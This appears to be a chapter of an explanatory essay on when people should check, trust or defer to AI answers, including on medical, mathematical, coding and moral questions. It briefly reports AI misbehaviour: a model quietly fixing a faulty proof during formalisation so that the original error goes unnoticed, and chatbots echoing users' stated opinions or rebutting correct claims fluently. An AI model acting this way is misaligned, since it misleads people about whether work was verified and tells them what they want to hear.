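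### False alarms, lasting harm and shared errors

The rule assumes that a check never rejects a correct answer. A cautious pharmacist might tell her to avoid a drug that is in fact safe for her. If this happens to a fraction f of correct answers and costs her M each time, checking beats accepting only when

(1 − p)dL > c + pfM

With f at 10% and M at $50, the call pays once L exceeds about $370 instead of $250.

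Expected loss is also an average, which suits a hospital that answers thousands of similar questions better than it suits a patient. The woman can't make up for a serious bleed with hundreds of uneventful nights. She might set L very high for harm she can't undo, but if she made it infinite, the rule would rank every option as equally bad, because they all have some chance of error, including asking a pharmacist. She should also give some weight to keeping her options open, since she can still take ibuprofen if she waits until the pharmacy opens tomorrow, but she can't undo a dose she takes tonight.

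When L is high, a second check may be worth its cost. In the example, 1% of answers are still wrong after the first call. If L is $10,000, and each further check costs $10 and catches 80% of the remaining errors, the second check saves an average of $80, the third $16 and the fourth only $3.20, so she should stop after three.

This calculation fails if the checks share the same errors. Two pharmacists who use the same outdated handbook will both miss what it leaves out. A second chatbot trained on much the same text as the first may catch only a tenth of the first one's errors. At 25 cents a question, it is still worth asking once L exceeds $50. But she may treat its agreement as a thorough check and skip the call to the pharmacist.

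Having many answers to check doesn't by itself justify checking them, even though small errors add up. If a wrong answer costs $20, a $10 check prevents an average loss of 80 cents. A thousand unchecked answers would cost about $1,000 in errors, while checking them all would cost $10,000. Checking is more worthwhile when many people use the same answer. If a clinic copies a chatbot's paragraph into a leaflet for 1,000 patients, a single $10 check covers all of them and prevents an average loss of $800. Checking is also more worthwhile when a plan needs every answer to be right, because one wrong answer then means losing the whole plan.

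### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

A user may misjudge how often an AI system is right overall, or she may know the overall figure but be unable to tell which answers to doubt. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately measures how much each problem worsens decisions. In its model, a person forms her own answer, sees the AI's recommendation and then chooses between them. Her *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she follows the AI.

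Suppose a nurse and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions about medicines, and one of them is right each time. Fifty questions are about common drugs, and the chatbot is right on 45 of them. The other 50 are about rare combinations, and the nurse is right on 35 of those. If she always followed the chatbot, she would get 60 right, and if she never did, she would get 40. Guo and colleagues call the better of these scores the *rational baseline*. If she followed the chatbot on common drugs and herself on rare combinations, she would get 80, which is the *rational benchmark*. The difference of 20 is the most she can gain by using both sources well, and they express her losses as fractions of it:

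reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / 20

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / 20

Here R is the benchmark of 80, B is her actual score, and Rᵐ is the best score she could get at her own reliance level.

If the nurse follows the chatbot on all the common drugs and on 30 of the rare combinations, she will get about 68 right. That is the best possible score for someone who follows it 80 times, so her whole loss, 12/20 or 0.6, comes from relying on it too much. If she follows it on 50 questions picked at random, her reliance level is ideal, but she gets only about 50 right, and her discrimination loss is 30/20, or 1.5. She needs to learn to recognise the rare combinations. Advising her to trust the chatbot less would lower her score, to about 46 if she followed it on 30 random questions.

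Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's recommendations had not improved results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this worsened their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

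In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' judgement, so the experiment was a weak test of how well people combine their judgement with an AI's. Participants benefited more from being told how accurate the AI was than from seeing words highlighted by importance, mainly because knowing the accuracy reduced discrimination loss.

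The main analysis probably overstates discrimination loss, because it compares people with an ideal decision-maker who can tell from the details of each case which side was right, which nobody could do in practice. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with cases grouped into broader categories and reached the same conclusions. Their framework also leaves out checking, because the person can only choose between two answers. But it improves on the common definition of overreliance as accepting a wrong answer. If a woman has a 60% chance of being right and no way to check, her best choice is to accept the answer of a source that is right 95% of the time, even though that answer will sometimes be wrong.

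### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

Some mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that allows this kind of verification.

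Readers depend on experts to check the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the actual error rate could be higher because experts could hardly have read most of the others in a day. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

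Asking another AI model to check a manuscript that has no Lean proof takes little effort, but it can raise false alarms. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the writer describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results and getting the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". That reply may be correct, or the proof may be sound, and a reader would need an expert to find out which.

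When a theorem has a Lean proof, checking that the theorem is true takes little more than running a program and confirming that the Lean statement matches the problem. This check is less informative about whether the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but anyone who treated the Lean result as a check on the original proof would have missed the mistake.

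Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean code, but one who wants to use the paper's estimate has to check the written proof of it.

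Outsiders can't check some results. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that the company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Many physicists hardly need the proof for their work, because the theory's predictions already match their data and they assume that it is sound.

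### Code that people cannot review fast enough

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Companies therefore usually ask a colleague to review each proposed change before merging it into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer within a year.

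By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

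In the rule's terms, checking had become more expensive, because time spent reviewing one change was no longer available for others. Leaving some low-risk changes unread can be reasonable in that situation, although approving a change without reading it catches almost no errors. Reviewers should start with the changes that have the highest value of (1 − p)dL/c, which is the expected saving for each dollar spent on review. A change to the payment system should usually come before a change to a button's colour.

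The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that reducing human review did no harm, because these measures miss many defects and don't show whether code will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have missed the same kinds of errors as the models that wrote the code, and those errors could take a long time to surface.

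Other data are mixed on whether AI-written code gets less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged changes that people had written with AI in open-source projects had received no outside review or comment. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Reviewers' comments per line of code also fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no detected AI use.

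### Forecasts and track records

Nobody can check a forecast against its outcome in time to use it. A user can check some of the facts behind it, such as the past scores cited in GPT-5.4's prediction about a coding test, but she has to judge the forecast mainly by how accurate the system's earlier forecasts were.

One common measure of a track record is the *Brier score*, which is the average of (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time scores about 0.16. A short record is a poor guide, because even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 forecasts at 80%, the share of those events that happen will often differ from 80% by about nine percentage points through luck alone.

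Track records are harder to use with generative systems. If a model's training text describes an event, the model may be recalling the event rather than predicting it, so a fair test uses forecasts recorded before the event. A five-year forecast also takes five years to test, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. A good record of forecasting next month's prices may be weak evidence that a model can forecast the next decade.

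How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a fruit grower can spend $1,000 to protect her trees completely from a frost that would otherwise cost her $10,000. She should protect them whenever the chance of frost is above 10%. If a chatbot's estimate is 60% and the true chance is 40%, the error costs her nothing, because she would protect the trees either way. If its estimate is 5% and the true chance is 15%, she leaves them unprotected and her expected loss is $1,500 instead of $1,000.

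## Should a more accurate system replace a person's own judgement?

When a chatbot and its user disagree about a yes-or-no question, whichever is right more often on such questions is more likely to be right this time. So perhaps someone who consults a more accurate system should simply adopt its answers. Philosophers have long argued about whether people should defer to human experts in this way. A patient could put her own reasons aside and adopt her doctor's opinion, or she could keep her reasons and give the doctor's opinion a lot of weight.

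### Replacing reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, who adapted Joseph Raz's account of political authority, holds that an authority's belief *preempts*, or replaces, a layperson's own reasons. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late, but she doesn't consider that or the price of a ticket in deciding to stop.

The main support for this view is the *track-record argument*. Raz imagines someone who makes up her own mind and then gives some extra weight to the authority's opinion. Her error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but stays at her own higher rate in the rest. Raz concludes that she would do best to let the authority's judgement replace hers altogether. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to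 choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time if they pick those occasions at random (0.75² + 0.25²).

*Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) defends the rival *total-evidence view*, on which an expert's word is always one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Lackey points out that people could match the rats without preemption if they weighed all their evidence and found that the expert's word always won. They could even beat the rats by following the expert except when they knew the expert was wrong, which would require the background knowledge they would have to set aside under preemption.

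Zagzebski replies that an authority can lose its standing. If a physician told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should stop treating the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the advice looks outrageous only because of what the patient already knows, so the patient must have been weighing evidence all along. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) describes a partial defence by Thomas Grundmann. A layperson can reject an authority for reasons from outside the authority's field, such as a logical mistake or disagreement among experts. The patient doesn't need to know pharmacology to see that she can't swallow more than one pill a second.

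Preemption is harder to defend when the layperson knows something relevant that the authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him, which was probably sensible, since the instructor knew the route by heart. But if Bocheński had just heard about a storm on the instructor's route, it would have been foolish to ignore the storm just because the instructor was usually right.

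Some defenders of preemption accept a version of this point. In an example by Constantin and Grundmann, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They say the layperson may rely on her own eyes because the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose that authority even if the layperson saw the comet.

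### Artificial authorities

Jäger defines a source as an authority for someone if it is in a substantially better position than she is to know about a subject, and she correctly believes that it is. Because the difference must be substantial, he would not normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

Rico Hauswald has proposed an account of authority that covers both people and AI systems. Part of his case, as Bell explains, is that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposite side, denying that AI systems can have genuine expertise and rejecting the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. Expertise may well require more than accuracy, but people can sensibly rely on an accurate source that has no expertise, such as a thermometer.

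Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but argues against letting their outputs replace a user's own reasons. He thinks several objections to this replacement are stronger for AI than for human authorities. Users may assume that a very successful system has already considered everything they know. A system that shapes what people read can entrench their mistakes without their noticing. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI's unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it with.

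The worry about unexplained outputs applies less directly to chatbots, which readily give reasons, although those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But the worry about users' assumptions applies directly, because a detailed reply can seem to cover circumstances that the user forgot to mention.

Lange proposes that users defer to an artificial authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

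- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- *Undermined reliability*: there is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- *Conflicting authority*: a person or system of similar reliability disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He presents this as a total-evidence view, but it is close to preemption with exceptions. If none of the four situations applies, the user adopts the system's answer even if her own reasons favour a different one. The practical difference is that she has to keep those reasons in mind to notice when an exception applies.

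The exception for domain mismatch could cover most of what people ask a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody has validated such a chatbot on every subject. Lange concedes that few current AI systems meet his requirements for an authority. He thinks some narrow systems for reading medical images come close, since they have undergone rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question odd results.

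### How a novice can recognise an authority

All of these views assume that the user can tell which source is more accurate. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't rely on her own opinions about the subject, since she needs an expert because she knows too little about it. Hauswald describes the same problem for someone choosing between AI systems. For example, the woman might ask two chatbots whether she can take ibuprofen and get opposite answers.

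Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are hard to use because many of their premises are *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The woman may understand the claim that a drug impairs platelets but have no way to judge it. Goldman thinks she could still learn something by watching a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth answers, which may only show that someone is a practised debater.

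Both signs are weaker when the debaters are chatbots, because a chatbot can produce a smooth rebuttal of almost anything, including a correct claim. Lackey suggests that when novices can't tell which expert is more reliable, they can still judge who explains the matter more clearly or listens more attentively. This may be a good way to choose a hospital's ethics consultant, who has to help a family think through a decision. But chatbots are usually clear and patient even when they are wrong, so these qualities are a poor guide to which chatbot's answer about ibuprofen to trust.

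*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that novices can try to assess either the issue or the people who testify about it, and that assessing the issue is extremely unpromising because experts are so much better trained. Assessing the source is easier with AI systems in one respect, because researchers can put the same thousand questions about medicines to two chatbots and count the errors, which would be impractical with two pharmacists. So a higher score on a test of drug questions is a better reason for the woman to prefer one chatbot over the other than a more fluent argument is.

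### What a disagreement shows

Suppose that a person answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and a system does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is no more likely to be wrong when the person is. On 100 questions, we should expect the following:

- Both are right on 63 (0.7 × 0.9).
- Only the system is right on 27 (0.3 × 0.9).
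- Only the person is right on 7 (0.7 × 0.1).
- Both are wrong on 3 (0.3 × 0.1).

The person and the system agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of those, or about 95%. They disagree on the other 34, and the system is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. If the person always adopts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets only 80 right. Raz is therefore correct that dividing the disagreements this way lowers her score when she has no other information.

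But her own opinion is still useful. If she ignores it, she will be 90% confident in every answer from the system. If she takes it into account, she will still give the system's answers, but she should be about 95% confident when she agrees with it and only 79% confident when she doesn't. Jäger describes a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's belief and a person's own independent reason can together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone.

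The difference in confidence affects whether she should check the answer. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches 80% of wrong answers, like the call to the pharmacist in the earlier example. At 90% confidence, the check is worth making if an error would cost more than $125. That threshold rises to about $275 when she and the system agree and falls to about $61 when they disagree. So even a person who plans to follow the system has a reason to form her own opinion first, at least if doing so takes little effort.

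Overriding the system's answer is much harder to justify. When the person and the system disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 that the system is right. To reverse those odds, the person needs a sign that is nearly four times as common in disagreements where she is right as in those where the system is right. A vague feeling that something is off probably isn't informative enough.

But her 70% is an average. She may answer some kinds of question better than the system does, as the nurse did with rare combinations of drugs, and overriding the system helps if she can recognise those questions. Suppose she feels certain about 20 of the 100 questions and gets 19 of them right, while the system gets 18 right. If she overrides the system only on those 20, her total rises from 90 to 91. If she had got only 17 right, it would have fallen to 89.

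### Shared errors

People and AI systems may make the same mistakes, for example because both learned from a popular article that was wrong. In the table, the person is always 70% accurate and the AI 90%, but the number of questions out of 100 that both get wrong varies. The last column gives the score of someone who always knew which one to follow when they disagreed.

| Both wrong | Right when they agree | System right when they disagree | Best possible score |
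|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 100 |
| 3 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% | 97 |
| 7.5 | 90% | 90% | 92.5 |
| 10 | 87.5% | 100% | 90 |

When both are wrong on 7.5 questions, the person's opinion gives her no evidence about whether the system is right. When they share more errors than that, their agreement is a reason to be slightly less confident in the system's answer. In the last row, she makes every mistake the system makes, so she can't catch any of them. In every row, the system is right more often than she is when they disagree, because it is more accurate overall.

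This also bears on Goldman's suggestion that novices look for agreement among experts. He warns against simply counting how many agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them add no support to the guru's view, and a rumour is no more credible after four people have repeated it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the number of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that agreement can sometimes add support even when the opinions are not independent.

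The earlier example of asking one chatbot five times supports Coady's general point. The five answers were far from independent, but their agreement still raised the chance of a right answer from 90% to just over 95%. Their agreement would have added nothing only if the later answers had been as likely to match a wrong first answer as a right one, as copies would be.

A user can also create shared errors by accident. She may adopt the system's answer if she reads it before thinking about the question, and the system may repeat her opinion if she reveals it when she asks. To learn something from agreement, she should form her opinion first and leave it out of the question.

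### Facts that the system lacks

People should tell the system any relevant facts. Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for back pain but forgets to mention her medication. "Yes" might be the right answer for 90% of the people who ask, but it would be dangerously wrong for her. The system's average accuracy is no guide here, because she knows she belongs to a group for which the answer is likely to be wrong.

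She can use both her own judgement and the system's here. Lange suggests asking the AI to update its assessment or weighing the new reason against its conclusion. Asking again is usually the better first step for someone who doesn't know much about drugs. If the chatbot then warns her against ibuprofen, the disagreement is resolved. If it still recommends the drug and doesn't mention the blood thinner, she should ask a pharmacist.

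Many facts that a system lacks shouldn't change the decision. The woman may remember taking ibuprofen last year without trouble, which the chatbot doesn't know. But this is weak evidence that the drug is safe for her, because most single doses would cause no serious bleeding even if the risk were far too high. Before she overrides the system because of a fact it lacks, she should ask how likely that fact would be if the system were right.

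People can also know things that are hard to put into a question. A nurse may notice that a patient looks much worse than yesterday before she can say why. That impression could be a good reason to doubt a system that has seen only the patient's test results. A hospital could measure how good a reason it is by recording such impressions before anyone knows the outcome and counting how often they are right when the system is wrong.

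### Experiments up to 2023

In principle, a person and a system that make different mistakes can do better together than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined how often this had happened. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. From 5,126 papers, they selected 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results.

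They distinguished *human augmentation*, in which people do better with AI than without it, from *synergy*, in which people and AI together also do better than the AI alone. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
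|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creating content rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing and drawing involve much routine work that AI can do well while people supply the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision,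 and then the person made the final choice.

The results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. The biggest difference was between tasks that people working alone did better than AI alone and tasks that AI alone did better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

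The hotel result is what we would expect if people had followed the AI in about 78% of disagreements without any idea of when it was right (55 + 0.78 × 18 ≈ 69). They would have scored higher by always following it. The bird result can't be explained this way, because choosing at random between the two answers would give a score between 73% and 81%. Participants must have had some ability to recognise which answers to accept. Some had seen descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of picture in front of them, which may have helped.

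Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, and many may simply favour their own answers. That habit does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI, but a lot when they are less accurate. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. People who favour their own answers may only need to learn how accurate the AI is, while people who can't judge when to trust themselves need help with particular cases.

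Combinations of a person and an AI did not do significantly better on average when the AI explained its suggestions or reported its confidence, which are two popular remedies. Results also didn't differ significantly between types of participant, who ranged from doctors to students and online workers. This gives some reason to doubt that professional training is enough to make people good at combining their judgement with a system's. But a doctor may have much more to add on her own patients, whom she can examine and question, than on the cases in an experiment.

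None of the experiments behind these findings used the models that people consult today. The last appeared in June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. More accurate models might make the losses larger, because the AI would do better alone on more tasks and each unwarranted override would do more harm. But a user can give a chatbot a missing fact or ask it to reconsider, which isn't possible with a program that only returns a label. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI can't do at all without the other's help.

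Even where AI alone is more accurate, a hospital may want a doctor to make the final decision because she can answer for it, or because patients' values differ. It would then be more useful to know which parts of the work to give to the AI than whether it should replace her. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of a task, assigned in advance. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing work this way could be anything from clearly harmful to very helpful.

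## Should people rely on generated advice for moral and personal choices?

The woman with the bad back had promised to help her brother move house but cancelled the night before. He is furious, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong and whether she should apologise. No reference work can settle this the way a drug reference can settle a question about ibuprofen. Researchers can measure a chatbot's accuracy only on questions where they agree on the correct answers, so she has no accuracy figure to help her decide whether to accept the reply.

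Nearly everyone would agree that she shouldn't pretend to have been in hospital, and a chatbot that suggested it would be giving bad advice. But thoughtful people who know all the facts still disagree about many moral questions, and some personal choices have a different right answer for each person. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent choosing between a promotion and more time with the children. Taking the promotion may be right for one parent and wrong for another with the same salary and number of children, because they care about different things. Parents usually know what they care about better than any adviser does, although people can misjudge what they will later regret.

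People can still test whether a chatbot's advice is stable. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022 when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The questions differed only in wording, but some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. On Vardi and Sedoc's scale, such advice would have no warrant.

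### The case against moral deference

*Moral deference* means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it. Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people feel that something is missing here, though they would see nothing odd in Eleanor's taking the same friend's word about a train time. Hills's explanation runs roughly as follows:

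1. Acting well means doing the right thing for the right reasons.
2. To do that reliably, a person has to understand why it is right.
3. A verdict accepted on trust doesn't give her that understanding.
4. So a person who defers may do the right thing, but she falls short of acting well.

Hills uses "understanding" to mean a set of abilities, such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose the woman apologises only because of the chatbot's verdict. She may be unable to tell her brother what she is sorry for, and she won't know whether cancelling lunch with him next month would be just as bad.

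Philip Nickel argued in 2001 that we should act from our own recognition of what morality requires, which we can't get by taking someone's word for it. Sarah McGrath concentrates on *pure* moral deference, in which a person already knows the relevant facts and takes only the moral verdict from someone else. She also points out that moral experts are hard to identify. We can find a good weather forecaster by comparing forecasts with the weather, but we have no similar independent check on moral judgement. The difficulty of identifying experts is the more serious problem for chatbots, because the case for relying on an opaque source has so far depended on testing it.

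Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism* (2026), argues that language models cannot track moral truth at all. On his view, a model's moral statements express a statistical average of the attitudes in its training text. But a model's answers about drugs can be accurate even though it has no contact with them, because people who did wrote down what they found. A model could learn moral truths in the same indirect way, if such truths exist and people's writing reflects them. If they don't exist, human advisers don't track them either.

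Dogkas's worry about averages is more persuasive. He thinks models treat uncommon views as noise, and that training on human ratings pushes their answers further towards the majority's. He offers no measurements, and a user can ask for a minority view. But someone who just asks what she should do may get advice that suits most people but not her. If her family treats a promise to a relative as close to sacred, the usual advice to look after herself first may be wrong for her.

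### Why people defer anyway

People often ask a wise friend what to do, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. Paulina Sliwa has defended moral testimony partly on this ground. A person who wants to do right by her brother, but suspects that anger or self-interest is distorting her judgement, may show good moral sense by asking someone less involved.

David Enoch defends moral deference by arguing that if someone else is more likely than I am to be right about whether an action would wrong other people, then insisting on my own judgement puts those people at greater risk of being wronged. Taking that risk so that I can act from my own understanding seems self-indulgent. Hills could reply that understanding also protects people, because a person who has it will make fewer mistakes later. That is a good reason to think about the question when there is time, but it hardly justifies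 acting on a judgement one has cause to distrust.

Both defences assume that the adviser's judgement is better than one's own, at least on this question. The woman may have a friend she has known for 20 years, whom she has seen treat people well or badly and heard say unwelcome things. The friend may also know the brother. The chatbot has only the woman's side of the quarrel, and she would like to be in the right. So even someone who would defer to a pharmacist has reason not to defer to a chatbot about her brother.

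Another reply is that a chatbot can give reasons. If it points out that her brother had already paid for a van and had nobody else to ask, and she sees for herself why this matters, she is no longer deferring to it. She can explain her apology and apply the same reasoning next time. But this reply works only if people judge the reasons for themselves, which experiments can test.

### Facts, considerations and verdicts

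The woman can ask the chatbot for three kinds of help. She can ask for *facts* that bear on the choice, such as whether lifting boxes would have made her back worse, and check the answers as she would any other factual claim. Many personal choices depend more on facts than they seem to. The parent considering the promotion may want to know how many evenings the new job takes up, and someone who already does that job would be the best source.

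She can also ask for considerations she has missed, such as whether she could have offered to pack boxes, or cancelled two days earlier when her back first hurt. She can weigh each suggestion herself, and a bad one does little harm if she recognises it. This fits Landes's advice to use chatbots for things one could work out with enough time. The main danger is that the list leaves something out. Five points in her favour and none in her brother's can mislead her even if every point is true, so she should ask separately for the best case he could make.

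The *verdict* is the hardest part of generated advice to justify relying on. It combines the facts and considerations with a judgement about how much each matters, and the person deciding can't see that judgement from the conclusion alone. In a personal choice, the judgement should be her own. A verdict can still be useful as a challenge to her thinking, especially if it is unwelcome, or as a way to find out what she wants. If she reads "take the promotion" and feels disappointed, she has learned something about her preferences.

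People may not have time to reflect on a choice, and some find it very hard to decide. If both options are acceptable, following a chatbot's suggestion does no more harm than tossing a coin. The situation is different when a mistake would harm someone else.

### Do people follow AI moral advice?

Krügel and colleagues tested whether reasons make moral advice more influential. In May 2023, they showed people a dilemma in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, which the researchers said was from either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who correctly recalled both the adviser and the advice. The table shows how many thought it right to push the stranger.

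| Adviser | Argument included? | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice made a large difference, but including an argument with it made no significant difference with either adviser. This weakens the reply that a chatbot avoids the problem of deference by giving reasons, since these participants seem to have followed the advice just as readily without them. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice rated their adviser lower as a moral authority than those who followed the "moral advisor" rated theirs, but they rated the identical advice as more plausible.

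Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any way out of a dilemma and justify their choice afterwards. That is possible, but they used only one dilemma, so they couldn't compare it with easier questions. Every participant also received advice, so the study had no baseline. Since most people in other studies think it wrong to push the stranger, the advice to push probably had the larger effect. The dilemma was imaginary, and participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Someone deciding whether to leave her husband might examine an argument much more closely.

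People also seem to think well of the advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from the model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. These ratings show how the advice struck readers, which is a poor guide to its quality when the writing is fluent and there is no agreed answer to compare it with.

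To study what people want from an AI adviser, Park and colleagues measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it by those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When participants chose which adviser to ask for advice, they picked the third 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

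This is some evidence that people seeking advice want more than agreement, but it is limited because the researchers inferred the favoured option from general values, and a participant might have preferred the other one. Park and colleagues also asked participants to imagine using the advisers for new tasks. Participants chose to use no adviser 12% of the time when the task was consultation, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. So people who welcome an AI system's opinion may still not want it to decide for them.

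### Sycophancy

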